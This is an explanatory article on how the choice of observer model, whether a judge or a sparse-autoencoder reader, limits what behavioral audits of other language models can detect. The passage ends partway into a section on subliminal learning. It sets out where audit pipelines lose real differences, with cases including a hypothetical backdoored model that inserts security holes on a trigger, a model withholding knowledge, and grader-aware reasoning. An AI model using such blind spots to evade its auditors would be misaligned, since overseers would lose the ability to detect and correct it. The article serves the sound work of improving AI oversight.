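# How the choice of observer model limits what behavioral audits of other models can detect

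## What an observer model is and what it looks at

A behavioral audit looks for unexpected or harmful tendencies in an AI model by examining its outputs. Typically, an auditor gives a new language model several thousand prompts and gets back more text than a small team can read. The auditor therefore uses a second model to score, sort or describe the answers, and works from the results. The model under audit is the *target model*. Any model that reads, describes or judges the target's outputs for the auditor is an *observer model*.

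Developers and outside evaluators both work this way. Before releasing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic generated tens of thousands of evaluation transcripts. Its experts read hundreds of transcripts by hand, and models assisted with extensive further review. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had even more material to review when it investigated a hack by a swarm of AI agents. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis of the material and was still somewhat unsure whether one AI had described the others correctly.

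Even an observer that makes no errors is limited by its audit method, which can return only certain findings. The set of all findings that a method could report is its *hypothesis space*. For example, Anthropic uses an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to check training transcripts for signs that the model in training is reasoning about how a grader will score it. The older model gets a description of this one behavior and a full transcript, and returns yes or no, so the check cannot report anything else odd about the transcript.

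How much this matters depends on whether the auditor already has a concept to test. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) separates tasks that act on a known concept from tasks that discover an unknown one. The auditor supplies the concept when asking "Does this answer flatter the user?" but has to discover it when asking "What is different about this model?" Even a familiar concept counts as unknown if the auditor could not have named it beforehand as the answer. An auditor who asks the open question has little protection against a gap in the hypothesis space, because the report does not show where a finding is missing.

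### Activations, features and latents

Some observers answer in words, while for others the auditor instead uses numbers that the model computes as it processes a text. A language model takes in text token by token and passes it through a stack of layers. At each token, each layer computes a vector called an *activation*, which is several thousand numbers long in a large model. The activation depends on the token and the text before it, so the word "bank" produces different activations in a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans.

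Researchers usually describe an activation as a mixture of *features*, which are properties of the text or context that the model represents. The term has no settled formal definition, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which would include an arbitrary blend of "cat" and "car". The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes anything a network has learned that people have not, such as an unfamiliar chemical structure that helps to predict how a protein folds. They preferred the third, which defines a feature as a property that a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron (one of its individual units) to representing, though they acknowledged that this is slightly circular. The problem with the second definition also applies to auditing, because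 a target may regularly behave in a way that nobody has a word for.

The usual assumption is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If features with directions w₁, w₂ and so on are present with strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, the activation is approximately the sum

f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …

The best-known example is from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a weak form of the assumption, that models represent some concepts this way, from a strong form, that they represent all concepts this way. The weak form has good support, but the strong form fails for some models.

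The individual numbers generally don't correspond to individual features, because networks store more features than they have dimensions. This is called *superposition*. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were active often, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Because these directions overlap, a measurement along one also picks up something of its neighbors, which is called interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts features as superposed only if their directions overlap and some decoder can still read each of them back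 to a given accuracy.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that attempts this recovery. It takes an activation x and computes a longer list of numbers a, then tries to rebuild x from a. In the notation of Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, the encoding and the reconstruction are

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Here the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the vectors b_enc and b_dec are learned in training, and σ is a simple function, such as the one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of a measures how strongly one learned unit, called a *latent*, is active. Each latent has a column in W_dec, which is a direction in activation space. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these directions, weighted by the entries of a, plus a constant. The full set of latents is called the *dictionary*.

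Training pushes x̂ towards x while keeping most entries of a at zero. One common way is to minimize

‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖a‖₁

where the first term measures the error of the reconstruction, the second adds up the sizes of the entries of a, and λ sets the balance between them. Another way is to keep the K largest entries and set the rest to zero. Peng and colleagues give the reason for wanting sparsity: a whole collection of texts may touch on a great many concepts, while a single sentence touches on very few.

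A small example shows what goes wrong without the penalty. Suppose each activation has two numbers and the dictionary has three latents, with directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87), spaced 120° apart. The activation (2, 0) is twice d₁. But the three directions add up to zero, so raising all three weights by the same amount doesn't change the result. The weights (2, 0, 0), (3, 1, 1) and (12, 10, 10) all rebuild the activation perfectly, but only the first set shows the auditor that a single property is present. The penalty selects that set because its weights add up to 2, while the others add up to 5 and 32.

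The same toy example shows how a dictionary can lose part of an activation. Suppose the properties behind d₁ and d₂ are both present with strength 2, so that x is 2d₁ + 2d₂, or about (1, 1.73). An encoder that measures x along each direction gets 1, 1 and −2, and σ sets the −2 to 0. Interference between d₁ and d₂ has halved both of their readings, so the reconstruction x̂ is about (0.5, 0.87), half of x. The missing part, x − x̂, is the *residual*. Training adjusts the encoder to make the residual small, but it seldom reaches zero.

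A latent therefore belongs to a dictionary that somebody trained after the model, and it may not match a feature of the model itself. Sharkey and colleagues note that many researchers say "latent" because "feature" already has several meanings, but Peng and colleagues use "feature" for the number that a latent produces and "concept" for the property it picks out. Latents don't come with names, so another language model usually looks at passages that activate a latent and passages that do not, and writes a label such as "mentions of dogs".

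### Judges, readers and joint dictionaries

A *judge model* is an observer that the auditor prompts for a verdict or a description in words. Claude Opus 4.8 acts as a judge in the check for reasoning about graders. In Petri, a set of open-source tests that Anthropic launched in October 2025, an "auditor" model simulates scenarios for the target, and a separate judge scores the transcripts for misaligned behavior. A judge needs only the target's text. Its hypothesis space depends on both the prompt and the model. A yes-or-no question allows two possible findings per transcript, while a request to describe anything unusual allows any description the judge might write. Even then, the judge can only describe differences it detects.

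With a *reader model*, the auditor describes the target's text using the observer's activations on it. Jiang and colleagues feed the text to Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and record which latents of a sparse autoencoder become active. The autoencoder has 65,536 latents, 61,521 of them labeled, and those labels make up most of the hypothesis space. The auditor needs access to the reader's internals but only to the target's text, so an auditor can run a model's answers through a reader even if the company that owns the model keeps its weights secret.

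An auditor can also train a single dictionary on the activations of several models at once, so that the latents show what the models have in common and what only one of them represents. If the target is one of those models, the auditor needs its activations, and so either its weights or the developer's cooperation. If they are all observer models that process the target's text, the auditor needs only that text from the target.

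Some methods have more access to the target's internals than any of these. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) fine-tunes the target itself, the open model Qwen3.6-27B, to answer questions about its own behavior in a separate role. The paper calls this role an "observer", but unlike a judge or reader outside the target, which has only the text, it shares the target's weights and draws on the same internal computation that produced the behavior.

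Observers that see only the text can still receive different amounts of information, so a comparison of two observers is fair only if both receive the same record. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gives an automated auditor transcripts that show the target's tool calls and written reasoning. Including the reasoning is deliberately unrealistic, since an observer of a real deployment would not have it.

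### Cause and trace

The *cause* of a behavior is whatever produces it, either inside the target or in its instructions. The *trace* is the mark the behavior leaves in the text. One of the training tasks in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* shows the difference. The researchers put a trait into the assistant's hidden instructions, such as talking like a pirate, and collected a response. The model being trained then had to explain the behavior from only the user's prompt and the response. The cause here is a line of instructions, and the trace is pirate vocabulary. A model that had picked up the habit from its training data could leave the same trace.

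An observer of outputs needs to represent only the trace. To report that one set of answers contains more pirate talk than another, it needs an internal representation of pirate talk, but it does not need the target's instructions or weights, or to resemble the target in how it produces such talk. Jiang and colleagues can therefore use one reader for texts from any model, because they interpret the data rather than the model that wrote it. A familiar objection to dictionaries, raised by Shi and colleagues, is that a network does not necessarily use a feature that words describe well. This is a serious gap when explaining the network's own reasoning, but it matters much less when labeling another model's text, because a latent that reliably responds to pirate talk is a good label for it whether or not the reader uses that latent.

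In return, the observer loses the ability to distinguish between causes that produce the same output. A wrong answer to a chemistry question reads the same whether the target lacked the knowledge or withheld it. In its search for reasoning about graders, Anthropic similarly counts cases where the reasoning appears in the model's outputs separately from cases where it appears only in the model's activations. A judge or reader of the text can find only the cases that appear in the outputs.

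Traces also differ in how much text they span. An answer may claim that the target ran code when it ran nothing. One transcript is enough to show this if it lists tool calls, because the trace consists of the claim and the missing call. Without a record of tool calls, a false claim may look identical to an honest one. Sycophancy, the tendency to shift an answer towards the user's stated view, often can't be identified from a single answer, because the target might have agreed with the user anyway. To detect it, the auditor has to compare answers to the same question with and without the user's opinion. An observer that processes answers one at a time can therefore miss sycophancy even if it represents every sentence well, unless a later step makes the comparison.

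An observer model can detect a behavior only if it occurred in the collected text. Anthropic acknowledges that its automated audit has limited coverage of scenarios with several agents and of very long tasks, and that some behaviors are too rare to characterize well with any feasible number of investigations. A better observer cannot fix these problems, because they are limits of the outputs it examines. To measure how much the observer itself limits detection, one has to compare observers on the same outputs.

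Let D be a fixed collection of the target's outputs and the texts the auditor compares them with, such as an earlier version's answers to the same prompts. Let T be the set of true differences between the outputs and the comparison texts, where a difference is "true" if a property occurs more often on one side, whether or not any observer detects it. Observers A and B each produce a report on D. The question is which differences in T appear in A's report but not in B's.

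## How a reader model turns another model's outputs into findings

Jiang and colleagues designed their method to find differences in a collection like D without the auditor saying in advance what to look for. It takes two sets of texts, usually two models' answers to the same prompts, and returns at most ten descriptions of properties that are more common in one set than in the other.

### The procedure

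The reader, Llama 3.3 70B, processed each answer separately. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) points out that the reader received the answers without the prompts, so it could not tell whether "Yes, you should do it" answered a question about helping a friend or hurting one.

At every token, the auditor takes the reader's activation at layer 50 and encodes it with a sparse autoencoder. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained this autoencoder on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of a million conversations between people and chatbots. The autoencoder turns each activation into a list of 65,536 numbers, of which about 120 are typically above zero.

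An answer of 300 tokens now has 300 such lists. The method reduces them to one by keeping each latent's highest value over all the tokens, so a single sarcastic sentence is enough to mark a long answer as sarcastic. To compare models, it then turns each value into a yes or a no: either the latent was active somewhere in the answer or it wasn't. The frequency fᵢ is the share of a model's answers in which latent i is active, and the method looks for latents with a large difference

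Δᵢ = fᵢ(target) − fᵢ(comparison)

When there are several comparison models, the method subtracts the highest of their frequencies from the target's, because the aim is to find what sets the target apart from all of them. If tables appear in 60% of the target's answers, 50% of one other model's and 5% of the rest, the difference is only 10 percentage points.

Other language models, mainly Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, handle the remaining steps. The method keeps the latents with the largest differences, up to 200, ignoring any difference below 0.03, and Gemini writes a new label for each. Goodfire's original labels describe what activated a latent in the chat data, so they can fit other texts loosely. When Jiang and colleagues compared successive OpenAI models, one latent had the original label "poetic descriptions of dynamic natural phenomena". Relabeling showed that it picks out answers that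 personify objects and settings.

Gemini then receives the new labels with example texts and the question "What are the most significant, interesting differences?" It merges labels that overlap, ignores those that don't match their examples, and writes at most ten hypotheses. A judge model then checks every answer for each hypothesized property, and a hypothesis counts as valid if the judge's frequencies differ by more than 1%. A difference therefore reaches the report only if the reader's latents register it and the judge confirms it.

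### A worked example

Suppose an auditor gives the same 100 prompts to a new and an old version of an assistant, and uses a dictionary of just three latents, for offers of further help, numbered lists and mentions of dogs. (All the numbers here are invented.) One of the new version's answers is "Boil it for six minutes. Want a recipe?" The latent for offers of help stays at 0 throughout the first sentence, then takes the values 1.2, 2.0, 3.4 and 0.8 on the four tokens of the second. Its maximum is 3.4. The other latents stay at 0, so the answer becomes (3.4, 0, 0), and then (1, 0, 0) after the conversion to yes or no. The auditor does the same for all 200 answers and counts:

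| Latent | New version | Old version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers of further help | 62 of 100 | 21 of 100 | +0.41 |
| Numbered lists | 48 of 100 | 55 of 100 | −0.07 |
| Mentions of dogs | 4 of 100 | 3 of 100 | +0.01 |

The latent for dogs falls below the threshold of 0.03 and drops out. The other two lead to the hypotheses that the new version offers further help more often and that the old version uses numbered lists more often. The judge finds offers of help in 58 of the new answers and 20 of the old ones, which confirms the first hypothesis. The second fails because the judge finds numbered lists in 47 answers from each version. The latent behind it had also been responding to dates. The final report's only finding is that the new version offers further help more often, by 38 percentage points. The report would be the same if the new version had also started inventing citations,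 since no latent here responds to them.

### Recovering known differences

To check the method, Jiang and colleagues first ran it on texts with known differences. They compared descriptions of films from one genre with 500 descriptions from outside that genre. They also had a model produce answers in 13 tones, such as casual or friendly, and compared each set with the plain versions. GPT-5 then scored how well the labels of the top five latents matched the true genre or tone, giving 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for an unrelated one. The average score was 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones.

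Some matches were direct, such as the top latent for the casual tone, which was labeled "Casual/cool slang and informal speech patterns". But the top latent for the "imaginative" tone was about groups of people gathering to share stories, and it scored 0. The scoring could also be harsh. The instruction for the "organized" tone asked for answers laid out as an FAQ, and the top latent picked out transitions between questions and answers. That latent describes the texts better than the word "organized" does, but it scored only 0.5.

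GPT-5 could also do the task without a reader, scoring 0.90 on genres and 0.78 on tones when the researchers showed it both sets of texts and asked for the main difference in one sentence. Both the reader and a judge can evidently recover a difference that runs through a whole set of texts.

### Readers and judges on the same answers

Most earlier methods have a language model describe the differences directly. One is VibeCheck, which Lisa Dunlap and others published in 2025. Jiang's team, which includes Dunlap, adapted VibeCheck's discovery stage into two baselines. In both, Gemini receives a prompt and the competing answers to it, and writes down what distinguishes the target's answer. A thousand prompts produce thousands of these notes. One baseline has Gemini summarize the notes in batches of a hundred prompts and then condense the summaries into at most ten hypotheses. The other sorts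 the notes into ten clusters by meaning and has Gemini write a sentence for each. Both baselines include the user's prompts, which the reader does not see, so the comparison involves more than a difference in observers.

Jiang and colleagues ran all three methods on answers to 1,000 chat prompts. Grok-4 stood out from nine other leading models for inviting further interaction (46 percentage points above the next model, GPT-5) and for clarifying ambiguities (20 points). Given a riddle about eggs in a carton that ends by asking how many eggs have left the basket, Grok-4 noted that the riddle never mentions a basket, and offered several interpretations. The clustering baseline also found Grok-4's invitations, with almost the same difference, so finding them did not require a reader model.

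The reports diverged on other models. Only the reader's report mentioned that answers from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, often contained garbled special characters, 35 points more often than the next model's. The judges did better at detecting errors by LLaVA-Next, a model that handles both images and text and was fine-tuned from the chatbot Vicuna-7B. The summarizing baseline reported that LLaVA-Next reasoned badly more often than Vicuna (by 5 points) and made more factual errors (by 2 points). The reader's report said that LLaVA-Next was more sarcastic and inserted stray words such as "nobody", but none of the reader's hypotheses about this pair concerned correctness, which most auditors would care about more than sarcasm. Jiang and colleagues found that, in general, their method identified specific properties, such as asking a clarifying question, while the judges identified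 broader qualities, such as flawed reasoning.

On average, the reader's hypotheses described larger differences in frequency than the judges' did. When the comparison involved many models, the reader's hypotheses also passed verification more often, but with only two models the rates were about equal. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the judges lose information when they condense thousands of notes into a few sentences, whereas counting a latent across answers is easy. In the comparisons of two models, the judges' hypotheses together covered as many of the target's distinctive answers as the reader's, or slightly more. A larger average difference doesn't mean a more useful report, because a rare habit can matter more than a common one.

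The reader has a clearer advantage in token use. Generating hypotheses for the comparisons with nine other models took 3.5 million tokens with the reader and over 25 million with either baseline. With two models, the reader used about half as many tokens. Most of the advantage in the larger comparisons comes from reuse. Once the reader has processed a model's answers, the auditor can compare them with any other model's, while a judge has to process the texts again for each comparison.

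The method can also compare one model with itself under different instructions. Jiang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 2,000 coding problems, with and without the line "[You are being evaluated]". The line made structured thinking 19 points more common and formal, academic definitions 18 points more common. The line "[You are being deployed in production]" also made step-by-step breakdowns more common, by about 18 points, so the shift toward structure may not be specific to evaluation.

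### Correlations and a phrase in Tulu-3

The same yes-or-no lists can show which properties tend to occur together. If P(i) is the share of texts in which latent i is active, and P(i, j) the share in which latents i and j both are, their normalized pointwise mutual information is

NPMI(i, j) = ln[P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))] / (−ln P(i, j))

The score is 0 if the latents are independent and 1 if they occur only together. For example, if both are active in the same 1% of texts, the formula gives ln(100)/ln(100) = 1. Many high scores are trivial because the two topics are closely related, as with dogs and pets. The method therefore keeps only high-scoring pairs whose labels have dissimilar meanings.

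As a test, Jiang and colleagues hid 10 generated texts among 990 from the Pile, a large and varied text collection. The planted texts included Croatian with many emojis, baseball rules explained in slang, and conservative economic opinions in an academic tone. The reader's latents recovered these combinations. An LLM given all 1,000 texts and asked to list up to ten correlations found the planted ones only sometimes, and its answer changed when the researchers shuffled the texts.

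A larger test used 10,000 texts, which the LLM processed in ten batches. When 1% of the texts were planted, it found the baseball slang in every batch but the Croatian emojis in only one. At 0.2%, it succeeded once in forty attempts across the four planted correlations. At these low rates, the reader's list of candidate pairs still included relevant ones, though in a smaller proportion. The researchers identified them by searching for pairs with a keyword such as "Croatian", "Russian" or "Slavic" in one label and "emoji" in the other. An auditor who didn't know the answer would have to notice the pair among the other candidates, and couldn't do so if the dictionary lacked such a label.

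The most convincing case was a correlation that nobody had planted. It appeared in a sample of 10,000 training examples for Tulu-3, an open model fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B. Latents for mathematics, lists and mathematical typesetting in the prompts correlated with latents for "hope" in the responses, because many responses to math problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The LLM baseline listed 100 correlations in the same data but missed this one.

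Jiang and colleagues then wrote new prompts to test whether Tulu-3 had learned to use the phrase. It had, and it used the phrase especially on problems that had several parts and featured a character, including some coding problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's fine-tuned version of the same base model, never used it. The phrase came from a formatting instruction given to the model that had generated the training data. A simple text search would have found the phrase at once, but only if somebody had thought to search for it.

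### The case for a large hypothesis space

Jiang and colleagues attribute successes like this to the size of the hypothesis space. A dictionary applies tens of thousands of labels to every text in one pass, including labels that nobody would have thought to check. The correlation search covers even more, because 65,536 latents form about 2.1 billion pairs. A judge's hypothesis space is in principle larger still, because it can describe properties for which no latent exists, but in practice it writes down only the few differences that seem most notable in the texts it reads. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed list of latents is less expressive than free description, but argue that latents make up for this by being easy to count.

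Sparse autoencoders need such a defense because they have done badly in other uses. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) reviews two large evaluations. One compared methods on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and found that latents gave no better predictions than the model's raw activations. The other covered 500 concepts and found that prompting a language model worked better than the autoencoder, both for detecting concepts and for making a model's output contain them. This is unsurprising, since a reconstruction contains less information than the activation it approximates. An auditor who already knows what to look for therefore has little reason to use a sparse autoencoder.

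Discovery is different because the auditor needs a list of candidates. Peng and colleagues argue that a dictionary provides one that is short enough to search and precise enough to be informative. In their example, a language model wrote a rhyming couplet whose second line ended in "rabbit". A unit for "rabbit" was active before that line began, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. A unit that responded to all animals would have left this unclear.

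They also argue that unreliable latents do less harm in discovery than in detection. A latent that responds to only half of the answers containing apologies is a poor apology detector, but it can still draw attention to a difference in apologies, which a judge can then measure properly. In Jiang's pipeline, latents propose concepts and a prompted judge checks them. The judge can reject false hypotheses, but the pipeline still misses any true one that no latent suggested.

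### Building a dictionary for the comparison

Jiang and colleagues used the same ready-made dictionary for every comparison. In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) trained a new dictionary for each pair of models to find where one model predicts text better than the other. They used about 80 million words of existing text, including web pages, code, books and scientific papers, and represented each word as a vector of 770 numbers. The first 768 come from Longformer, a separate language model for long documents, and represent the word in its context. The other two are the probabilities that the compared models gave to that word.

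Two numbers out of 770 would normally have little influence on what an autoencoder learns, so Tjuatja and Neubig scaled them up to 70% of the vector's magnitude. The dictionary has 3,000 latents, each of which groups words by context and performance. The method keeps a latent only if the models clearly differ on the words that activate it most strongly, for instance if the median gap in probability is above 0.1. A language model then labels each remaining group, and the researchers correct or discard labels that don't fit.

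The findings are very specific. The 13-billion-parameter version of the open model OLMo 2 predicted "wood" as an old spelling of "would" better than the 7-billion-parameter version did. The chat version of Llama 2 7B predicted the texts much worse overall than the base version. An average score would have hidden that it did better on 17 of the 26 features that separated the two, such as exclamation marks after emotional statements.

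A model can predict a word well without using it often, so Tjuatja and Neubig also checked whether their findings applied to text the models wrote themselves. They picked eight strings, such as "https" and the comma, and used the features to predict which of two models would produce each one more often. Six of the eight predictions were correct in 500 texts from each model.

BehaviorBox needs more access than Jiang's method because the auditor must obtain the target's word probabilities, not just its answers. It also still relies on an observer, Longformer, and Tjuatja and Neubig note that a poor match between Longformer's representations and the performance data can hide real differences. Because the method works word by word, it is better suited to detecting differences in spelling and punctuation than habits that show only over a whole answer, such as giving in to a user who objects.

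A ready-made dictionary has the opposite weakness, since its latents reflect the data its makers used. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the latents depend on the texts used for training and labeling, which affects the hypothesis space. They saw signs of this when they used latents to search six text collections for properties such as hedging. The search worked best on chat responses, reasoning traces and the Pile, which resemble the autoencoder's training data more than biology abstracts or short stories do. Relabeling the latents with text from the Pile and from chats helped mainly on collections similar to those texts.

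An auditor of ordinary chat answers is therefore applying this dictionary to text similar to the data it came from. Transcripts of AI agents at work are much less similar to that data. The interface to Goodfire's autoencoder accepted at most 2,048 tokens at a time, a tiny fraction of the length of many transcripts METR had to review.

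## When a real difference leaves the observer's report unchanged

A real difference is *invisible* to an observer when it leaves the observer's report unchanged, as the invented citations do in the worked example with three latents.

To define this exactly, let P be the distribution of the target's answers to the audit's prompts, so that P(x) is the probability of the text x, and let Q be the same for the comparison model. The observer is a map φ that turns a text into a description, such as a list of active latents or a judge's verdict. When the texts come from P, the descriptions have a distribution of their own, φ(P). The difference between the models is invisible to the observer if

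P ≠ Q but φ(P) = φ(Q)

Many differences are only partly hidden, so it helps to measure how far apart two distributions are. Their *total variation distance* is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)|

where A ranges over all sets of texts. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if the models never produce the same text. It also measures how well anyone could tell the models apart. If a coin toss decides which model writes a single answer, the best possible guess about its author is right with probability (1 + TV)/2.

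By the *data-processing inequality*, describing the texts can't increase the distance:

TV(φ(P), φ(Q)) ≤ TV(P, Q)

The inequality holds because every set of descriptions corresponds to the set of texts that receive them, so any gap between the descriptions is also a gap between the texts. The reverse doesn't hold, because no set of descriptions can separate two texts that have the same description. The inequality also covers observers that involve chance, such as a judge that sometimes gives different verdicts on the same text.

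When a difference is hard to detect, auditors usually collect more answers. Suppose one model uses bullet points in 60% of its answers and the other in 40%, and they are otherwise alike. The distance is 0.2, so a guess based on a single answer identifies the model correctly 60% of the time. With 100 answers from the same model, a guess based on whether most of them have bullet points is right about 98% of the time. Any distance above zero grows in this way as the sample grows. But if φ(P) = φ(Q), any number of descriptions of one model's answers has the same distribution as the same number of descriptions of the other's. The auditor can then do no better than chance, even if the two models never produce the same text.

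### A warning in the wrong place

Suppose two models answer questions about home repairs with the same two passages, a warning to switch off the power and a set of instructions. Model A always puts the warning first, and model B always puts it last, which is dangerous for a user who follows the steps while reading. The models never produce the same text, so the distance between them is 1. The reader's dictionary has one latent for safety warnings and one for instructions, and neither depends on position. (The values are invented.)

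| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the passages | Warning, instructions | Instructions, warning |
| Warning latent, by passage | 3.1, 0 | 0, 3.1 |
| Instruction latent, by passage | 0, 2.4 | 2.4, 0 |
| Maximum of each latent | (3.1, 2.4) | (3.1, 2.4) |

The latents still show the order passage by passage. Taking each latent's maximum removes that order, and the distance falls from 1 to 0.

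In a real reader, each activation depends on the text before it, so the warning latent might peak at 3.1 for model A and 2.9 for model B. Taking the maximum would preserve that small gap, but converting it to yes or no would erase it. Whether the difference is visible depends on the observer. A latent for warnings at the start of an answer would reveal it, and a judge comparing the two answers side by side would probably notice it immediately.

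### Where a pipeline loses differences

Jiang and colleagues' method applies several such maps in a row. Once a stage has removed a difference, later stages can't restore it unless they use the original texts. The final judge does use them, but only to check the hypotheses it receives.

An observer that doesn't receive the prompts can miss a real difference between two models. If half the prompts ask about kind acts and half about cruel ones, a model that approves only of the kind acts and a model that approves only of the cruel ones will both answer "yes" half the time, so the observer receives the same mix of answers from each. The version of the method in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* avoids this by giving the observer each prompt with its answer, then pooling over the answer's tokens only.

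The reader may also fail to represent the distinction, even when its activations differ between the two texts. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a standard language model almost surely produces different last-token activations for any two different texts. The proof assumes smooth components, random starting weights and a finite number of training steps. Someone could still deliberately make two texts produce the same activations, for instance by giving two tokens the same initial vector. The researchers found no matching activations in billions of comparisons across six models, and they reconstructed exact input texts from activations. A map that gives every text a different output preserves total variation distance, so in principle the reader's raw activations lose no information about the texts.

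A reader can still lack a feature that tracks the distinction. Suppose one model correctly gives naphthalene's melting point as 80 °C and another gives it as 110 °C. The reader's activations differ because the numerals do. But if the reader has never learned the melting point, no direction in its activations separates the true statement from the false one, and the auditor can at best learn that the numerals differ. Even when the reader has the feature, the dictionary may have no latent for it.

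The next step, pooling, discards count and length as well as order. An answer that apologizes once and one that apologizes nine times both get a 1 for apologies. No entry records an answer's length, and in one comparison the reader's report did not mention that a fine-tuned model's answers were about a seventh as long as the original's. Length does have an indirect effect, because a longer answer gives every latent more chances to become active. If a latent has a 0.5% chance of being active at each token, independently of the other tokens, it will be active somewhere in 29% of 68-token answers and 92% of 496-token answers. The terse model then seems to do less of many unrelated things, and the list does not show that length is the common cause.

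Averaging over tokens would preserve proportions, but a single abusive sentence in a long answer would barely change the average. Jiang and colleagues list their method of aggregating latents among the choices that others could refine.

After pooling, the method counts each latent separately, so it loses information about which latents occur together. Suppose half of one model's answers contain both medical advice and a suggestion to see a doctor, and the other half contain neither. Half of the second model's answers contain only the advice, and the other half contain only the suggestion. Each latent appears in 50% of each model's answers, so both differences are zero, although only the second model gives medical advice without the suggestion. The search for correlations could find this, but only if the auditor runs it separately on each model's answers and compares the results.

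Ranking by frequency places rare but serious behaviors near the bottom. Suppose a new version of an assistant recommends a lethal dose of a medicine in 1 of every 10,000 answers, and the old version never does. If the new version answers ten million questions a day, it recommends a lethal dose about a thousand times daily. An audit of 1,000 answers has about a 10% chance of including one of these recommendations. With 30,000 answers the chance rises to about 95%, but the difference in frequency is still about 0.0001, or 1/300 of the method's cutoff of 0.03, and a larger sample would only make that estimate more precise.

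Lowering the cutoff would let in too much noise. If two models are identical, a latent that is active in half of all answers will typically differ in frequency by about 0.02 between samples of 1,000, purely by chance. Chance also produces differences in rare latents. Among 30,000 answers from each model, the lethal recommendation would appear about three times for the new version and never for the old one. But if a latent is equally common in both models and is active three times in total, all three cases have a one in eight chance of coming from the new version. A dictionary with tens of thousands of latents would produce many such splits. A person who read the three answers would recognize the danger at once, so the auditor could rank latents by how harmful their content is. That requires deciding in advance what counts as harmful, which an open search is meant to avoid.

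A difference in frequency also mixes two quantities that *Simple LLM Baselines* separates. A judge compares pairs of answers to the same prompts. Let f be the share of pairs to which a property applies, and a the share of those in which the expected model shows it more. The net difference is

f(2a − 1)

A property that applies to 10% of pairs and always points to the target scores 0.1, the same as a property that applies to every pair but points to the target only 55% of the time. An auditor looking for dangerous behavior would usually care more about the first. In one test, the researchers used ordinary user prompts to compare a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice with the original. The hypothesis about harmful advice applied to only 3.4% of the pairs but identified the right model in all of them.

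Summarizing up to 200 latents in ten hypotheses can merge findings that an auditor would want to keep apart. If one latent responds to advice to stop taking a prescribed medicine and another to short, blunt sentences, a hypothesis such as "gives more direct advice" covers both but hides the medical advice. A milder version of this happened with the model trained on risky financial advice. The judge-based method produced the description "unethical, dangerous, or harmful" for the model's advice, whereas a hypothesis from the reader's latents was "advice presented as a simplified or overly confident solution". Both are accurate, but only the first would alarm someone skimming the report.

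Finally, the judge can reject a true hypothesis. For example, a latent for obscure references might lead to the correct hypothesis that the new version invents citations, but a judge that can't look anything up may find the same number of suspicious citations in both versions' answers and reject it. Judges do better when the property is visible in the text. *Simple LLM Baselines* found that a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the stable version. A simple pattern search showed an increase from 0.7% to 13.9% of answers, and the judge found that the hypothesis applied to 11.4% of pairs.

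Correctly rejecting a hypothesis can also discard a real difference. In the example with three latents, the hypothesis about numbered lists came from a latent that also responded to dates. If the old version did mention dates more often, the mistaken label caused the method to miss that difference.

### Behaviors that never reach the text

In all these cases, the texts differ, but the pipeline loses the difference. P and Q also depend on the prompts, though, and two different models can behave identically on some prompts. Suppose a model has learned to insert a security hole whenever a programmer mentions a certain company. If no prompt in the audit mentions the company, P and Q may be equal, in which case the inequality makes the distance zero for every observer. Detecting the difference would then require other prompts or access to the model's internals. *Simple LLM Baselines* includes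 such a case, in which a model had learned to assume its user was a woman but never stated this in response to the test prompts.

A behavior can also be absent from a sample by chance. The lethal recommendation would be missing from about 90% of samples of 1,000 answers, even though P and Q differ. A larger sample does help in this case, provided the observer can detect the behavior when it occurs.

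Exact equality between P and Q is rarer than it seems, though. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extended the result on activations to a model's outputs. Two different system prompts (the instructions that precede a conversation) almost surely lead a model to assign different probabilities to the next token, whatever the user asks. An instruction to love owls therefore slightly changes which numbers the model writes when a user requests a list of random numbers, even though the list never mentions owls.

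### Subliminal learning

In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that such traces can pass a trait from one model to another, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. The researchers tell a model, the *teacher*, that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. They ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers and keep only the answers made up entirely of numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the *student*, on 10,000 of these answers, without the instruction about cats, and ask it questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

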